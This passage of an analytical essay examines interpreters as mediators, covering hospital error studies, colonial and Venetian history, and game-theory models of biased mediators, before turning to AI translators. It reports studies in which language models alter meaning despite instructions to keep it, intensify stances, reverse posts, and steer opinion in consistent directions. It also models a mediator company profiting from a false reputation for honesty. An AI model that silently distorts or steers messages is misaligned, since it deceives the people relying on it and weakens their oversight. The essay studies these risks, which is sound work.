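Training was associated with a much larger difference. Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less. In the more trained group, 2% of errors had potential consequences, compared with 12% in the less trained group. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues, 2023), a review of 37 studies, also reports this result. Years of experience had no such association.

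These figures are a better guide to the risk for patients than to the power of interpreters. As with the missing "if" on the river, an omission doesn't show whether anyone intended it, and the totals don't show whose words were left out. At a hospital in Fiji, Price (1975) found that interpreters made more errors when translating patients' words for the psychiatrist than when translating the psychiatrist's words for patients. The interpreters may have taken more care over the psychiatrist's words, but many of the patients were acutely psychotic, and their speech may have been harder to translate.

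People can disagree even about how serious an error is. When three physicians scored two of the transcripts in the 2003 study, they agreed only about 60% of the time. After they discussed their differences and refined the method, a single analyst scored the rest.

Laws and colleagues (2004) re-examined the same 13 visits to see whether the interpreter was translating at all, a question that bears more directly on power. In about 30% of the 1,211 segments they scored, the interpreter was speaking as a participant in the conversation. Some of those moments may have been harmless, such as asking a mother to repeat a date. Still, an interpreter who speaks independently that often has many chances to change the direction of a conversation.

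How worried we should be depends partly on why training helps. Trained interpreters may know more medical vocabulary, in which case much of the distortion in hospitals comes from lack of skill. Or they may have learned to stop answering on other people's behalf, in which case training restrains their use of power. The Massachusetts figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also didn't assign interpreters to training at random, so those who sought out more of it may have been more careful to begin with.

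Patients have good reason to want an interpreter despite the errors. In one American study that Kwan and colleagues reviewed, the share of patients with limited English who gave adequately informed consent to a procedure rose from 29% to 54% after a hospital provided telephone interpreters at the bedside, though English-speaking patients still did better. This benefit also makes patients dependent, because someone who needs an interpreter to understand an operation is in no position to dismiss a careless one.

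### Captives, clerks and families

Historians have less evidence to work with, partly because speech left no trace before sound recording and most interpreters had low status (Takeda and Baigorri-Jalón, *New Insights in the History of Interpreting*). It is often easier to learn how an employer recruited, rewarded or punished an interpreter than what the interpreter said.

Spanish expeditions in the Americas regularly kidnapped people to use as interpreters, but Hernán Cortés received his most important one as a gift. In 1519 a Maya community on the Gulf coast gave him twenty women, including Malintzin, also known as Malinche or Doña Marina, who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztec empire. Cortés already had Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya in captivity. At first Cortés spoke Spanish to Aguilar, Aguilar spoke Maya to Malintzin, and Malintzin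 spoke Nahuatl to the Aztec envoys. After she learned Spanish, Cortés no longer needed Aguilar, and she interpreted between the two sides alone.

Malintzin's circumstances explain a good deal of her loyalty to the Spaniards. Her previous owners had given her away, and her safety depended on the expedition's success. She also gained status. Nahuatl speakers called Cortés "Malinche" after her. She had a son with him, married one of his captains and received villages that owed her tribute, though it is hard to know how much of this she could have refused.

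The Spaniards depended on Malintzin most when the stakes were highest. According to Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier on the expedition, a woman in the city of Cholula warned her that its people were about to ambush the Spaniards. Malintzin told Cortés, whose men and their allies then killed many of the inhabitants. Historians still disagree about whether there was a plot. Cortés questioned some local priests before he attacked, but he had to do so through his interpreters.

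Once the Spanish Crown governed the territory, it appointed official interpreters and wrote rules for them, which Takeda and Baigorri-Jalón single out for their sophistication. Sixteenth-century laws forbade interpreters to accept gifts from indigenous people and required them to swear that they would translate without hiding or adding anything. A law of 1537 also let an indigenous witness bring a Spanish-speaking acquaintance to check whether the interpreter was translating properly.

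Takeda and Baigorri-Jalón see these appointments as a sign that the Crown recognised indigenous people's right to be heard. But interpreters also had to convey the *requerimiento*, the formal demand that a people hand over its land to the Crown. Even a perfect translation of that demand would have served only the Crown, so an interpreter can be accurate and still serve the interests of whoever decides what gets translated.

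Venice had a different problem in Istanbul, where many of the people able to interpret for it were subjects of the Ottoman sultan. Its resident envoy negotiated through interpreters called dragomans, many from Catholic families settled in the city. A dragoman worked for Venice, but the sultan's officials could imprison or kill him. European envoys often complained that dragomans toned down their messages out of fear.

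From 1551, Venice sent young Venetians to Istanbul to learn Turkish. It also gave dragomans salaries and found posts for their relatives, so that a whole family's prospects depended on its goodwill. The arrangement suited the families, who married among themselves and passed the profession down the generations. It probably made them more loyal, but it also made them harder to replace, since knowledge of the Ottoman court stayed within a few households. Loyalty to Venice could also be fatal, as in 1649, when the Ottomans executed Venice's chief dragoman, Giovanni Antonio Grillo, during the war between the two states over Crete.

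Malintzin and the dragomans had different reasons to be loyal, but in both cases the employer tied the interpreter's fortunes to its own. Loyalty sometimes mattered more than competence, and Takeda and Baigorri-Jalón note that interpreters' rank often depended on loyalty to the employer as well as on qualifications. A hospital that pays its interpreters a wage also ties their interests to its own, though much more loosely.

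Working for one side could also bring punishment from the other. A chapter by Shi-chi Mike Lan in the same book is about Taiwanese interpreters whom Allied courts treated as war criminals after the Second World War. Convicting someone of a crime committed while interpreting implies that an interpreter does more than pass on other people's words.

### Conduit or participant

Interpreters' professional ideal is close to the Spanish oath. The textbook rule, according to *Communication Skills of Medical Interpreters*, is to "add or subtract nothing". On this view, the interpreter is a conduit through which meaning passes unchanged. *Semi-professional language mediators in patient-provider interactions in Germany* found some part of this ideal in every interview with doctors and interpreters. *Invisible labour* describes the ideal as strongly held in British maternity care too, although interpreters'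 work there often goes beyond it.

Wadensjö rejected the idea that an interpreter is only a channel. She argued from her recordings that interpreters coordinate a conversation as well as translate it, for instance by sorting out a misunderstanding before it grows. Sometimes only the interpreter can see a misunderstanding coming, and translating the next sentence without mentioning it would hardly be better interpreting. Dysart-Gale (2005) interviewed 17 experienced medical interpreters and concluded that the conduit model neither fully described their work nor gave them enough guidance on ethical decisions.

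Even the definition of a faithful translation leaves room for judgement. Lang thought a perfect interpreter would say whatever was culturally appropriate in the other language, which in an extreme case might mean staying silent where the speaker had spoken, or speaking where the speaker had not.

Meyer (2020) defends part of the older view, comparing an interpreter to a messenger who reports what an absent person has said. On this account, the interpreter's main task is to reproduce what the speakers do with their words, such as asking, promising or refusing. Someone who answers a patient's question without first translating it has, in Meyer's view, stopped interpreting.

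The conduit model fails to describe what interpreters do. Professional interpreters depart from it even in research interviews. *The interpreter as co-interviewer* examined four interviews between researchers and patients, in which the interpreters edited information, took control of the interview and sometimes took over the respondent's role. Meyer's definition is still useful, because it lets the parties say when an interpreter has gone beyond the task.

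Telling interpreters to participate freely also has risks. Some people want them to act as advocates for the patient or as guides to the patient's culture. In *Interpreting in healthcare*, a medical interpreter describes a colleague who twice told a patient's wife to obey her husband, as "a good Hispanic, Christian woman" would. The colleague may well have considered this cultural guidance.

Davidson's position falls between these two and seems the most useful. Interpreters can never simply repeat what people say, but they can treat both sides evenly, for example by translating both the doctor's asides and the patient's, or by dropping both. Davidson also saw a danger in the gap between interpreters' official role and their real one, because a hospital that believes its interpreters only translate has no reason to supervise the other decisions they make. A hospital could easily make the same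 mistake with an AI system it bought as a translator.

### Restraints that a machine does not feel

Many people would rather have a relative interpret than a professional. Edwards and colleagues (2005) arranged interviews with members of five ethnic groups in England, who said they preferred family and friends because they trusted them. Although untrained interpreters often make serious errors, the patient may be worried about something other than accuracy. A daughter may not know the word for "pancreas", but she will usually be on her mother's side, and she will still have to face her mother afterwards.

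An AI system has no relatives on either side. This is an improvement for people who fear an interpreter related to the other party, but a patient who relied on a daughter to interpret gets no substitute for her loyalty.

Officials cannot frighten a translation system into softening an ultimatum, as they could Venice's interpreters. But if training has left the system with a tendency to soften anger, the incentives used with human interpreters, such as higher salaries or jobs for relatives, will not correct it. Courts can still fine the company that runs the system, which gives the company a reason to look for such faults.

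A dragoman who lied also risked his sons' careers. A company that sells an AI interpreter can lose customers over a scandal, but its customer is often the hospital, and a hospital pleased with shorter visits may not hear from the patients whose questions went unanswered.

Professional codes are harder to transfer to software. One of the interpreters interviewed in Germany said she signed a confidentiality agreement and told patients they could therefore trust her. Software can't make that promise, and the operator who makes it on the software's behalf may also be storing the transcripts.

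A code also gives an interpreter grounds to disobey an employer. Suppose a hospital manager tells an interpreter to leave out the risks of an operation. A human interpreter can refuse, resign or warn the patient in a language the manager doesn't understand. Many would not dare, but the manager cannot be sure that a particular interpreter will comply. An AI model may refuse too, if its developer has trained it to, but the operator can look for a model that complies. If the interpreters had been human, the village that bribed the river company to delete a condition would have needed a willing accomplice for each conversation, and any of them might have revealed the deletion.

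NCIHC (2025), an American council for health care interpreting, argued that AI tools could not replicate the cultural understanding and ethical judgement of qualified human interpreters. The council speaks for a profession that AI may displace, and in the hospital recordings the interpreters' judgement often favoured the hospital. Its point about ethics is strongest in cases like the concealed risks, where protecting the patient depends on the interpreter being willing to defy the employer.

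The tendency to serve the employer does carry over to AI. Davidson's interpreters picked up the hospital's priorities on the job, while an operator could give an AI interpreter the same priorities in one line of instructions, such as "keep the patient on topic". But an inspector can demand to see a written instruction, whereas Davidson had to record and compare whole conversations to discover an unwritten habit.

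An interpreter's method also affects how much they can intervene. Hornberger and colleagues (1996) tested a system for visits by 49 Spanish-speaking mothers after childbirth, in which a remote interpreter translated while people were still talking. The translations were more accurate than with ordinary interpreting in the room, and both the doctors and the mothers said more. The doctors and mothers preferred the new system, but the interpreters did not. One likely reason for the results is that someone who translates continuously has less to remember and no pause in which to ask questions or compose a summary. A hospital choosing an AI interpreter faces a similar choice between a system that translates each sentence as it comes and one that talks to the patient and then reports to the doctor.

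## How far a biased mediator can mislead people who suspect it

People who distrust an interpreter can discount its good news or ignore it. Economists have worked out how much this protects them, using mathematical models where everyone draws the right conclusions from what they know about everyone else's motives. Real villagers would reason less well, so the models are more useful for showing what the protection depends on than for predicting what anyone would do.

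### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk means messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that commit nobody to anything and that the listener cannot check. It can still be informative. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) gives the example of telling a stranger the time, since nobody has a reason to mislead the stranger. But the other side learns nothing from a cheap-talk threat such as "we will fight unless you give way", because a party that would never fight has as much reason to make it as a party that would.

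Jain and Roy (2026) point out in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that cheap talk can always end up as babbling, the economists' term for talk that carries no information. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, and the listener is then right to ignore them.

Bayesian persuasion instead assumes that the speaker chooses a rule for what to report before learning the facts, that the listener knows the rule, and that the speaker cannot depart from it afterwards. In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must by law report all the results to the judge. The prosecutor can still choose an investigation that is likely to produce helpful results.

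The judge is "Bayesian", meaning that the judge revises beliefs by the laws of probability. The only limit this puts on the prosecutor is that if some reports raise the judge's belief in guilt, others must lower it, so that the average stays where it began.

### An offer from upstream

Suppose the upstream village offers to release extra water next summer if the downstream village repairs a canal now. The downstream village thinks such an offer has a 0.3 probability of being sincere. It accepts if that probability is at least 0.5, which makes sense if accepting an insincere offer is as bad as rejecting a sincere one. The mediator can tell which offers are sincere, and the company that runs it earns a fee for every deal.

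If the mediator reports faithfully and the village knows it, the village accepts the 30% of offers that are sincere.

If the village knows that the mediator will say whatever secures a deal, it rejects every offer. The mediator labels every offer "sincere", so the village still puts the probability that an offer is sincere at 0.3. The company does worse than an honest one would, because the village rejects the sincere offers too.

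Now suppose that the company publishes a rule and cannot break it. The mediator will describe every sincere offer as sincere, and also a fraction x of the insincere ones. A village that hears "sincere" should then believe it with probability

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x}$$

The probability that an offer described as sincere really is sincere stays at 0.5 or above as long as x, the share of insincere offers that the mediator describes as sincere, is no more than 3/7. At exactly 3/7, the mediator describes 60% of all offers as sincere, half of them falsely, and the village accepts them all. Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example has the same numbers: a judge who knows that 70% of defendants are innocent convicts 60% of defendants.

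If the village wrongly believes that the mediator is faithful, the mediator can call every offer sincere and the village will accept them all.

| What the village believes about the mediator | Offers accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| It is faithful (true) | 30% | 100% |
| It says whatever secures a deal (true) | 0% | 70% |
| It follows the 3/7 rule (true) | 60% | 70% |
| It is faithful (false) | 100% | 30% |

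A village with no mediator would reject everything and be right 70% of the time. Under the 3/7 rule it is also right 70% of the time, so it gains nothing from the mediator's knowledge, while the company gets twice as many deals as it would with an honest mediator. The village loses nothing either, because as long as it is right about how the mediator behaves, it can always ignore the mediator. It does worse than it would with no mediator only in the last row, where its belief is mistaken. The mediator can therefore harm the village only if the village believes it when it shouldn't. In the terms used for the missing "if", the published rule is a case of steering, and the false reputation makes manipulation possible.

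A mediator whose rule the village knows can get at most 60% of offers accepted. This limit is the village's starting belief that an offer is sincere divided by the belief it requires before accepting, 0.3/0.5, so a more demanding village would lower it. If the village could commit to accepting only offers at least 90% likely to be sincere, the limit would fall to a third. The company's best rule would then pass only one in 21 insincere offers, and the village would decide correctly 97% of the time. But the village would find this policy hard to keep, because an offer with a 60% chance of being sincere is still worth accepting when it arrives.

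The ceiling also assumes that the mediator can see for itself whether an offer is sincere. Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, distinguish being bound by a rule from being able to verify the facts it applies to. Suppose the mediator knows only what the headwater village tells it. If one story led to more acceptances than another, the village would tell that story whether or not it meant to keep its word. Both stories must therefore lead to acceptance equally often, so the lower village's belief stays at 0.3 and no deals are made. A translator that knows only the words is in this position, but a system that also reads the sluice gauges, or remembers which promises the village kept in past summers, may not be.

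### Partial trust

The lower village will seldom be certain whether the mediator is faithful. Suppose it thinks the mediator is either faithful or calls every offer sincere. The arithmetic is then the same as for the published rule, with the village's estimate of the chance of dishonesty in place of x. The village accepts every offer described as sincere unless it puts that chance above 3/7, or about 43%.

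A village that is 60% sure of the mediator's honesty behaves like one that trusts it completely, so a dishonest mediator gets all of its deals accepted. Once doubt passes 43%, the village rejects everything, including sincere offers reported by a faithful mediator. The change is abrupt because the village can only say yes or no. If it could respond to doubt by repairing less of the canal, moderate suspicion would give it some protection.

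Too much doubt can harm everyone. In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, an envoy of Alexander Haig, the American Secretary of State, warned the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it had been false. Kydd shows that a mediator who takes no side and wants only to avoid war has the same problem, because telling each party that the other is determined makes both more likely to concede. On this account, a party believes advice to back down only from a mediator who shares its interests and would have told it to stand firm if that could have worked.

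Kydd's example of a successful mediator is Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who went to Belgrade in 1999 when NATO was preparing a ground invasion. Serbia could believe his warning of an invasion because Russia was on its side. The example is suggestive at best, since NATO had also been bombing Serbia for months, and Kydd notes a dispute over whether the threat of invasion mattered at all. But the logic applies directly to a company that earns a fee per signature, so being neutral between the villages would not make its warnings credible.

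### Biased mediators in company

Sometimes people suspect the source of the information as well as the mediator. *Peddling Influence through Intermediaries* (Li, 2010) models a government that passes information to the public through a newspaper. The government may be honest or have an agenda, and the newspaper may be honest or biased. The public acts on what the newspaper prints, later learns the truth, and then judges both. The government loses some credibility by going through a newspaper the public doubts. But if the story turns out to be false, the public cannot tell which of the two lied, so the government and the newspaper share the blame.

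If the government and the newspaper may have the same agenda, sharing the blame matters more than losing credibility, and a biased government lies more through the newspaper than it would directly. The public makes allowances for an honest source when it first reads the story. Once it learns the story was false, it has much stronger grounds to suspect the newspaper, which takes some of the suspicion off the government. Anything that discourages the newspaper from lying therefore also makes the government more truthful. If the newspaper leans the opposite way, the loss of credibility matters more and the effect reverses.

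Li also considers a newspaper with no agenda that occasionally gets the message wrong. A few such errors make a biased government that cares enough about its reputation less truthful, because the public will blame the newspaper for a false story. A translation system known to make mistakes could give the villages the same excuse. The headwater village could claim that its reservoir was nearly empty and, when the others saw it full, blame the system. The result depends on the villages eventually learning the truth, and Li's main model assumes that honest parties report truthfully.

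A message may also pass through several intermediaries. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies chains of intermediaries who all want to influence the final decision and cannot commit to a rule. When nobody randomises, the chain conveys no more than direct talk would, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference. The *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) proves that making any one intermediary more biased can only shrink the set of possible outcomes. So a badly biased intermediary does damage anywhere in the chain, and honest intermediaries elsewhere cannot repair it.

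None of these conclusions holds once people randomise, and a biased mediator can then improve communication. *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction* describes a case in which the mediator shares the expert's bias and still helps, but only if the expert could have conveyed some information by talking directly.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) instead assumes that everyone along the chain commits to a public rule, starting with the sender. The mediators have no information of their own and can only blur what reaches them. Adding one self-interested mediator never benefits the sender, because the mediator must also want to pass the message on. But the sender can do better with two mediators than with one. The first may want to blur a message for its own benefit, but refrain because the second would then blur it further and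 wipe out the first's gain.

This result is only a weak reason to route messages between villages through two companies. It concerns the sender's benefit, which may come at the listener's expense. It also requires each company to know and trust the rule of the company before it. The main model doesn't cover yes-or-no decisions like the lower village's, though Arieli and colleagues extend the results to them in appendices.

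### What a neutral mediator adds

A mediator with no stake in the outcome can sometimes help people communicate better than they could face to face. The usual setting for this result is a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982. In the river example, the headwater village must decide how much extra water to release, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the lower village knows how bad its shortage is, and the headwater village considers every point on the scale equally likely. The headwater village wants to release exactly as much as the shortage requires. The lower village always wants 0.1 more, a difference called the bias. Each village's loss is the square of the distance between the amount released and the amount it wanted.

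If they cannot communicate, the headwater village releases 0.5 and its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

If the villages share a language, the lower village cannot credibly give an exact figure, because it would always exaggerate. It can credibly say whether its shortage is above or below 0.3. The headwater village then releases 0.65 if the shortage is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below. When the shortage is exactly 0.3, the lower village wants 0.4, halfway between the two releases, so it never gains by sending the wrong message. The headwater village's average loss falls to 0.0308.

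Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, worked out the best that a neutral mediator can do if both sides know its rule and the decision-maker remains free to ignore its advice. With a bias of b, the lowest possible loss is

$$\frac{b(1-b)}{3}$$

which is 0.030 when b is 0.1. One rule that achieves this uses three recommendations. The mediator recommends releasing 0.10 if the lower village reports a shortage below 0.04, 0.18 if it reports one between 0.04 and 0.32, and 0.66 if it reports more. But in one case out of 126, chosen at random, it recommends 0.10 whatever the village has reported.

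These random cases make the rule work. Without them, a recommendation reserved for shortages below 0.04 would lead the headwater village to release about 0.02, and a village with a tiny shortage would exaggerate to get more. Because the lowest recommendation is occasionally given when the shortage is serious, the headwater village does best to release 0.10 on hearing it. A village with no shortage also wants 0.10, so it has no reason to lie. The randomness destroys some information, but people reveal more than enough to make up for it.

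The mediator's advantage depends on how far the villages' interests differ:

| Bias | No communication | One direct message | Best neutral mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The figures for direct talk, which follow from Jain and Roy's formulas, allow only a single message. Goltsman and colleagues show that for biases up to 1/8, two rounds of direct conversation do as well as the best mediator. Between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the best mediator, and above 1/2, neither conversation nor mediation helps. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) proves that if the listener has only two options, such as accepting or rejecting, a trusted mediator can't give either side a better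 result than a long direct conversation could. With three options, a mediator can improve on such a conversation for both sides.

At a bias of 0.1, communication through the best mediator lowers the headwater village's loss by 0.0533. A single direct message would achieve about 98% of that reduction, all but 0.0008. The mediator therefore adds almost nothing for villages that share a language. For villages that don't, the whole reduction depends on the mediator, and the company could threaten to withhold all of it. Goltsman and colleagues remark that a mediator who only relays messages adds no value, since the informed party could send them directly. The villages on the river can't communicate directly, so even a relay would be worth a great deal to them.

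### When nothing gets through

Even a better mediator cannot always get the parties to reveal what they want to hide. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) considers two countries in a dispute over something worth 1. The first would win a war with probability 0.4, say, and a war would cost it 0.1. Only the second knows its own cost of war, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The first country can demand 0.5, which the second will always accept, or gamble on demanding 0.9, which the second will accept only if war would cost it 0.5. The gamble is worth 0.6 on average, so the first country takes it, and half the time the result is war.

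Honest talk would prevent the war. But a second country with a high cost of war would keep only 0.1 if it admitted it, and could keep 0.5 by pretending its cost was low. A mediator doesn't remove that incentive to lie. If the mediator will pass on what it hears, the country lies to the mediator too. The country can safely tell the truth to a mediator that keeps it secret, but then the truth can't help prevent the war.

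Fey and Ramsay prove that the possible outcomes are the same with a mediator as with direct talk, whatever the mediator's bias or procedure, as long as three conditions hold: the parties' secrets concern their own costs, either side can refuse a settlement, and the mediator knows only what they tell it. In their reanalysis of data on 688 disputes between states, mediators who only carried information and had no outside source of it made no significant difference to whether a dispute ended. On the river, such a mediator could help as much as a common language would, but no more.

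A mediator can achieve more when the parties have other kinds of secrets. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies disputes in which each side has private information about its strength, and so about who would win. A mediator who keeps one side's weakness confidential can do better than simple direct talk. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) assumes that the parties do not fully know what a settlement is worth to them. A mediator who meets each in private can help them find out, and can then always reach an efficient settlement.

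*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, by Dai and Merotto (2026), examines when a neutral mediator can convey any information between several parties who each have a secret and each make a decision. One of their motivating examples is RealPage, whose software combined private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. In their model, every firm wants its rivals to charge more, and the mediator cannot pay firms to be honest and can only offer them information.

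If the firms' secrets are their costs, no mediator can pass any information between them. A firm with high costs wants to charge more, but it earns little on each sale and so gains less when its rivals raise their prices. No set of recommendations that the firms would want to follow can reward both high-cost and low-cost firms for telling the truth. If the secret is how strong demand is, mediation can work. A firm that admits to weak demand will face lower prices from its rivals, but it sometimes learns in return that their demand is weak too. Admitting weak demand is worthwhile only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average.

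When such mediation works, some firms gain and none lose, but this does not count the effects on tenants and other customers. The ten villages would likewise have to ask whether successful mediation harms anyone outside the conversation.

### What the villages would have to know

Most of these results assume that the parties know the mediator's aims, or at least how likely each possible aim is. This is a strong assumption for an AI mediator, because the company could publish the 3/7 rule and later secretly replace it. A village that expected this would treat the mediator as one that says whatever secures a deal, and the company's 60% would fall to zero. Rasmusen (2008), in *Biased Experts in a Sender-Receiver Model*, similarly concludes that a biased person who collects information through an intermediary does best when unable to secretly pass the bias on to the intermediary. A company with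 an agenda may therefore benefit from letting outsiders inspect its instructions.

Knowing the mediator's bias does not always help the listener. Jain and Roy cite earlier research in which a listener does better when a speaker's bias stays hidden, because speakers with different interests then send the same messages. A rule requiring companies to disclose their interests could therefore sometimes reduce what the villages learn. This does not justify secrecy on the river, where the village can lose the most by wrongly trusting the mediator.

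The calculations also assume that everyone starts from the same beliefs. Suppose the company knows that 60% of upstream offers are sincere, while the lower village still thinks the figure is 30%. The village tolerates the same 3/7 rule as before, but will now accept about 77% of offers. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara examine a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. No experiment the politician could run will help on average if the two start with the same beliefs, but one may help if their beliefs differ.

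A more serious problem is that the village's starting belief of 0.3 may itself have come from the mediator. If the village formed it by watching the river for decades, the mediator has to take it as given. But if everything the village knows about its neighbours came through the mediator, a few years of slightly flattering reports could raise the starting belief to 0.5. The village would then accept every offer by default, and the mediator could stop reporting on sincerity.

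The models also assume that the listener knows what the messages mean. In cheap talk, a word's meaning is what the listener can infer about the facts from its use. The headwater village can act on "above 0.3" because it knows which shortages lead the lower village to say it. The judge in the courtroom knows which tests the prosecutor ordered. A village that has never understood its upstream neighbours doesn't know how they use their words, or how the mediator uses the words it delivers. The village may think "sincere" means certainly sincere when the mediator uses it for even odds. It can then make the mistakes in the last row of the table of offers even if nobody lies.

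The villages can learn to correct for this if they see what happens afterwards. Under the 3/7 rule, half of the accepted offers would bring no extra water. A village that kept count could learn how far to trust the word "sincere" without understanding the other language or seeing the company's instructions, provided it could tell whether a lack of extra water was due to a broken promise or a dry summer.

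## Changing what people say to each other

A mediator can influence the villages without vouching for anyone's sincerity. Passing on what people say involves choices, and those choices remain even if a company forbids its system to comment or advise.

Suppose in a bad summer the village near the river's mouth sends this message to the headwater village: "Our children are drinking from ditches. Open the sluice by Friday, or we will come up to it ourselves." In the lower village's language, the verb for "come up" can mean either "visit" or "raid". The mediator could change the message in at least five ways.

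| Change | What the headwater village receives |
|---|---|
| Omission | "Open the sluice by Friday, or we will come up to it ourselves." |
| Softening | "Our children need cleaner water. Could you open the sluice this week? We may come up to see it." |
| Emphasis | "We will come up to the sluice ourselves unless you open it by Friday. Our children are drinking from ditches." |
| Choice of sense | "Our children are drinking from ditches. Open the sluice by Friday, or we will march on it." |
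| Added context | The full message, and then: "The lower village made a similar threat two summers ago and did nothing." |

Leaving out the children turns a plea into a bare threat. The softened version may prevent a quarrel, as Venice's dragomans perhaps did when they toned down an envoy's words. But the headwater village will be badly surprised if a crowd arrives on Saturday. Moving the threat to the front doesn't change any facts. The added note may also be true, but it gives the headwater village a reason to ignore the deadline. "March on" is a legitimate translation of the verb, though "visit" would be too.

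A careful human interpreter might ask the lower village which it meant, but AI models often don't ask. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) had eight models translate recipes from various cultures without naming the target language, giving only a loaded word such as "enemy", "neighbour" or "coloniser". In 15,680 responses covering 17 languages, the models decided for themselves instead of declining or asking what the user wanted, and changing the loaded word changed their behaviour. The researchers left out the language on purpose, and messages on the river would come with more context, but neither village would know that the model had made a choice.

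Models sometimes change a text in ways their instructions rule out. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people had written in 2021, before language models were in wide use. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models significantly changed the essays' meaning.

Models can also harden a message. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the sender uses a model to write and the recipient uses one to read. They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote a short argument for that position. A fresh session of the same model then read the argument and picked which of the five positions it seemed to express.

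Across 112 propositions, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time with the default prompts. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. GPT-5.4 recovered strong agreement 99.6% of the time but mild agreement only 14.7%, and it turned nearly all the mild positions it missed into strong ones. If both villages relied on such a system, "we would rather you opened the sluice" could arrive as an ultimatum. GPT-5.4's overall score rose from 59% to 78% when Liu and colleagues had it reason for longer and review its own work as an impartial outsider would.

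This is a harsh test, partly because people also find it hard to tell agreeing from agreeing strongly. On the one proposition that Liu and colleagues also gave to nine human readers, individual readers matched the majority's verdict 74% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4. The model also had to invent an argument from a label, so a translator that has the speaker's own words should do better.

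### Edits that lean one way

Changes to messages steer the villages only if they lean in one direction.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, looked for such a lean in nine language models. Eight had downloadable weights and one, gpt-5.6-luna, was proprietary. The models worked on human-written texts about 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. In one task they turned a sentence of argument into a social media post, and in the other they improved a post published on Twitter. They had standing instructions to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The researchers worded each request three ways and collected five answers to each wording.

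Five classifiers then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with human-written texts whose position was known. The researchers combined the five scores, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers, and defined the bias as the edited text's score minus the original's.

All the models showed a directional bias. Google's gemma-3-12b-it shifted the Twitter posts significantly on all six topics, towards "in favour" on five and towards "against" on atheism. The other models were biased in largely the same directions, though the bias was not significant for a few combinations of model and topic. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, a summary of the research, lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the models favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those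 they pushed against.

Many of the edits kept the writer's position but expressed it more strongly. One person had joked, with a feminist hashtag, that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made them ugly. A Llama model turned this into a proud declaration of being "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

The main results leave out edits that landed on the opposite side from the original, because people would be unlikely to publish them. On some topics, these reversals were common:

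| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → in favour | gpt-5.6-luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

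Random mistakes would have reversed posts about equally often in both directions. The proprietary model reversed far fewer posts than Gemma on most of these topics, but it was still about 20 times as likely to reverse a post against feminism as one in favour.

Sarcasm caused some of the reversals. Someone had mocked the alarm about ice cracking in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model edited this into a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice.

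Political opinion is probably not the whole explanation. Gemma made posts about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump more favourable, which a habit of turning complaints into praise would explain better than support for one party. Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models for their views and found only a moderate correlation, 0.41, between the answers and the bias in the models' edits. On atheism, the answers and the edits leaned in opposite directions. A habit of turning complaints into praise would not be neutral on the river either, because it would do the most harm to the villages with the most to complain about.

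The same possibility casts doubt on the measurements, because a classifier that learned from human posts may mistake a model's cheerful style for support. The combined scores correctly classified 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments when humans had written them, but they could be less accurate on a model's prose. As a check, the researchers told Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views, and the measured bias moved in the expected direction. This suggests the scores track opinion, though human readers have yet to confirm how large the shifts are. All the texts were in English, so the experiment covers editing but not translation.

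LinkedIn offered a similar tool for improving posts, which it withdrew after more than two years. Its users could read the new version and reject it. The lower village cannot do this because it cannot read what the headwater village receives.

### The unseen neighbour

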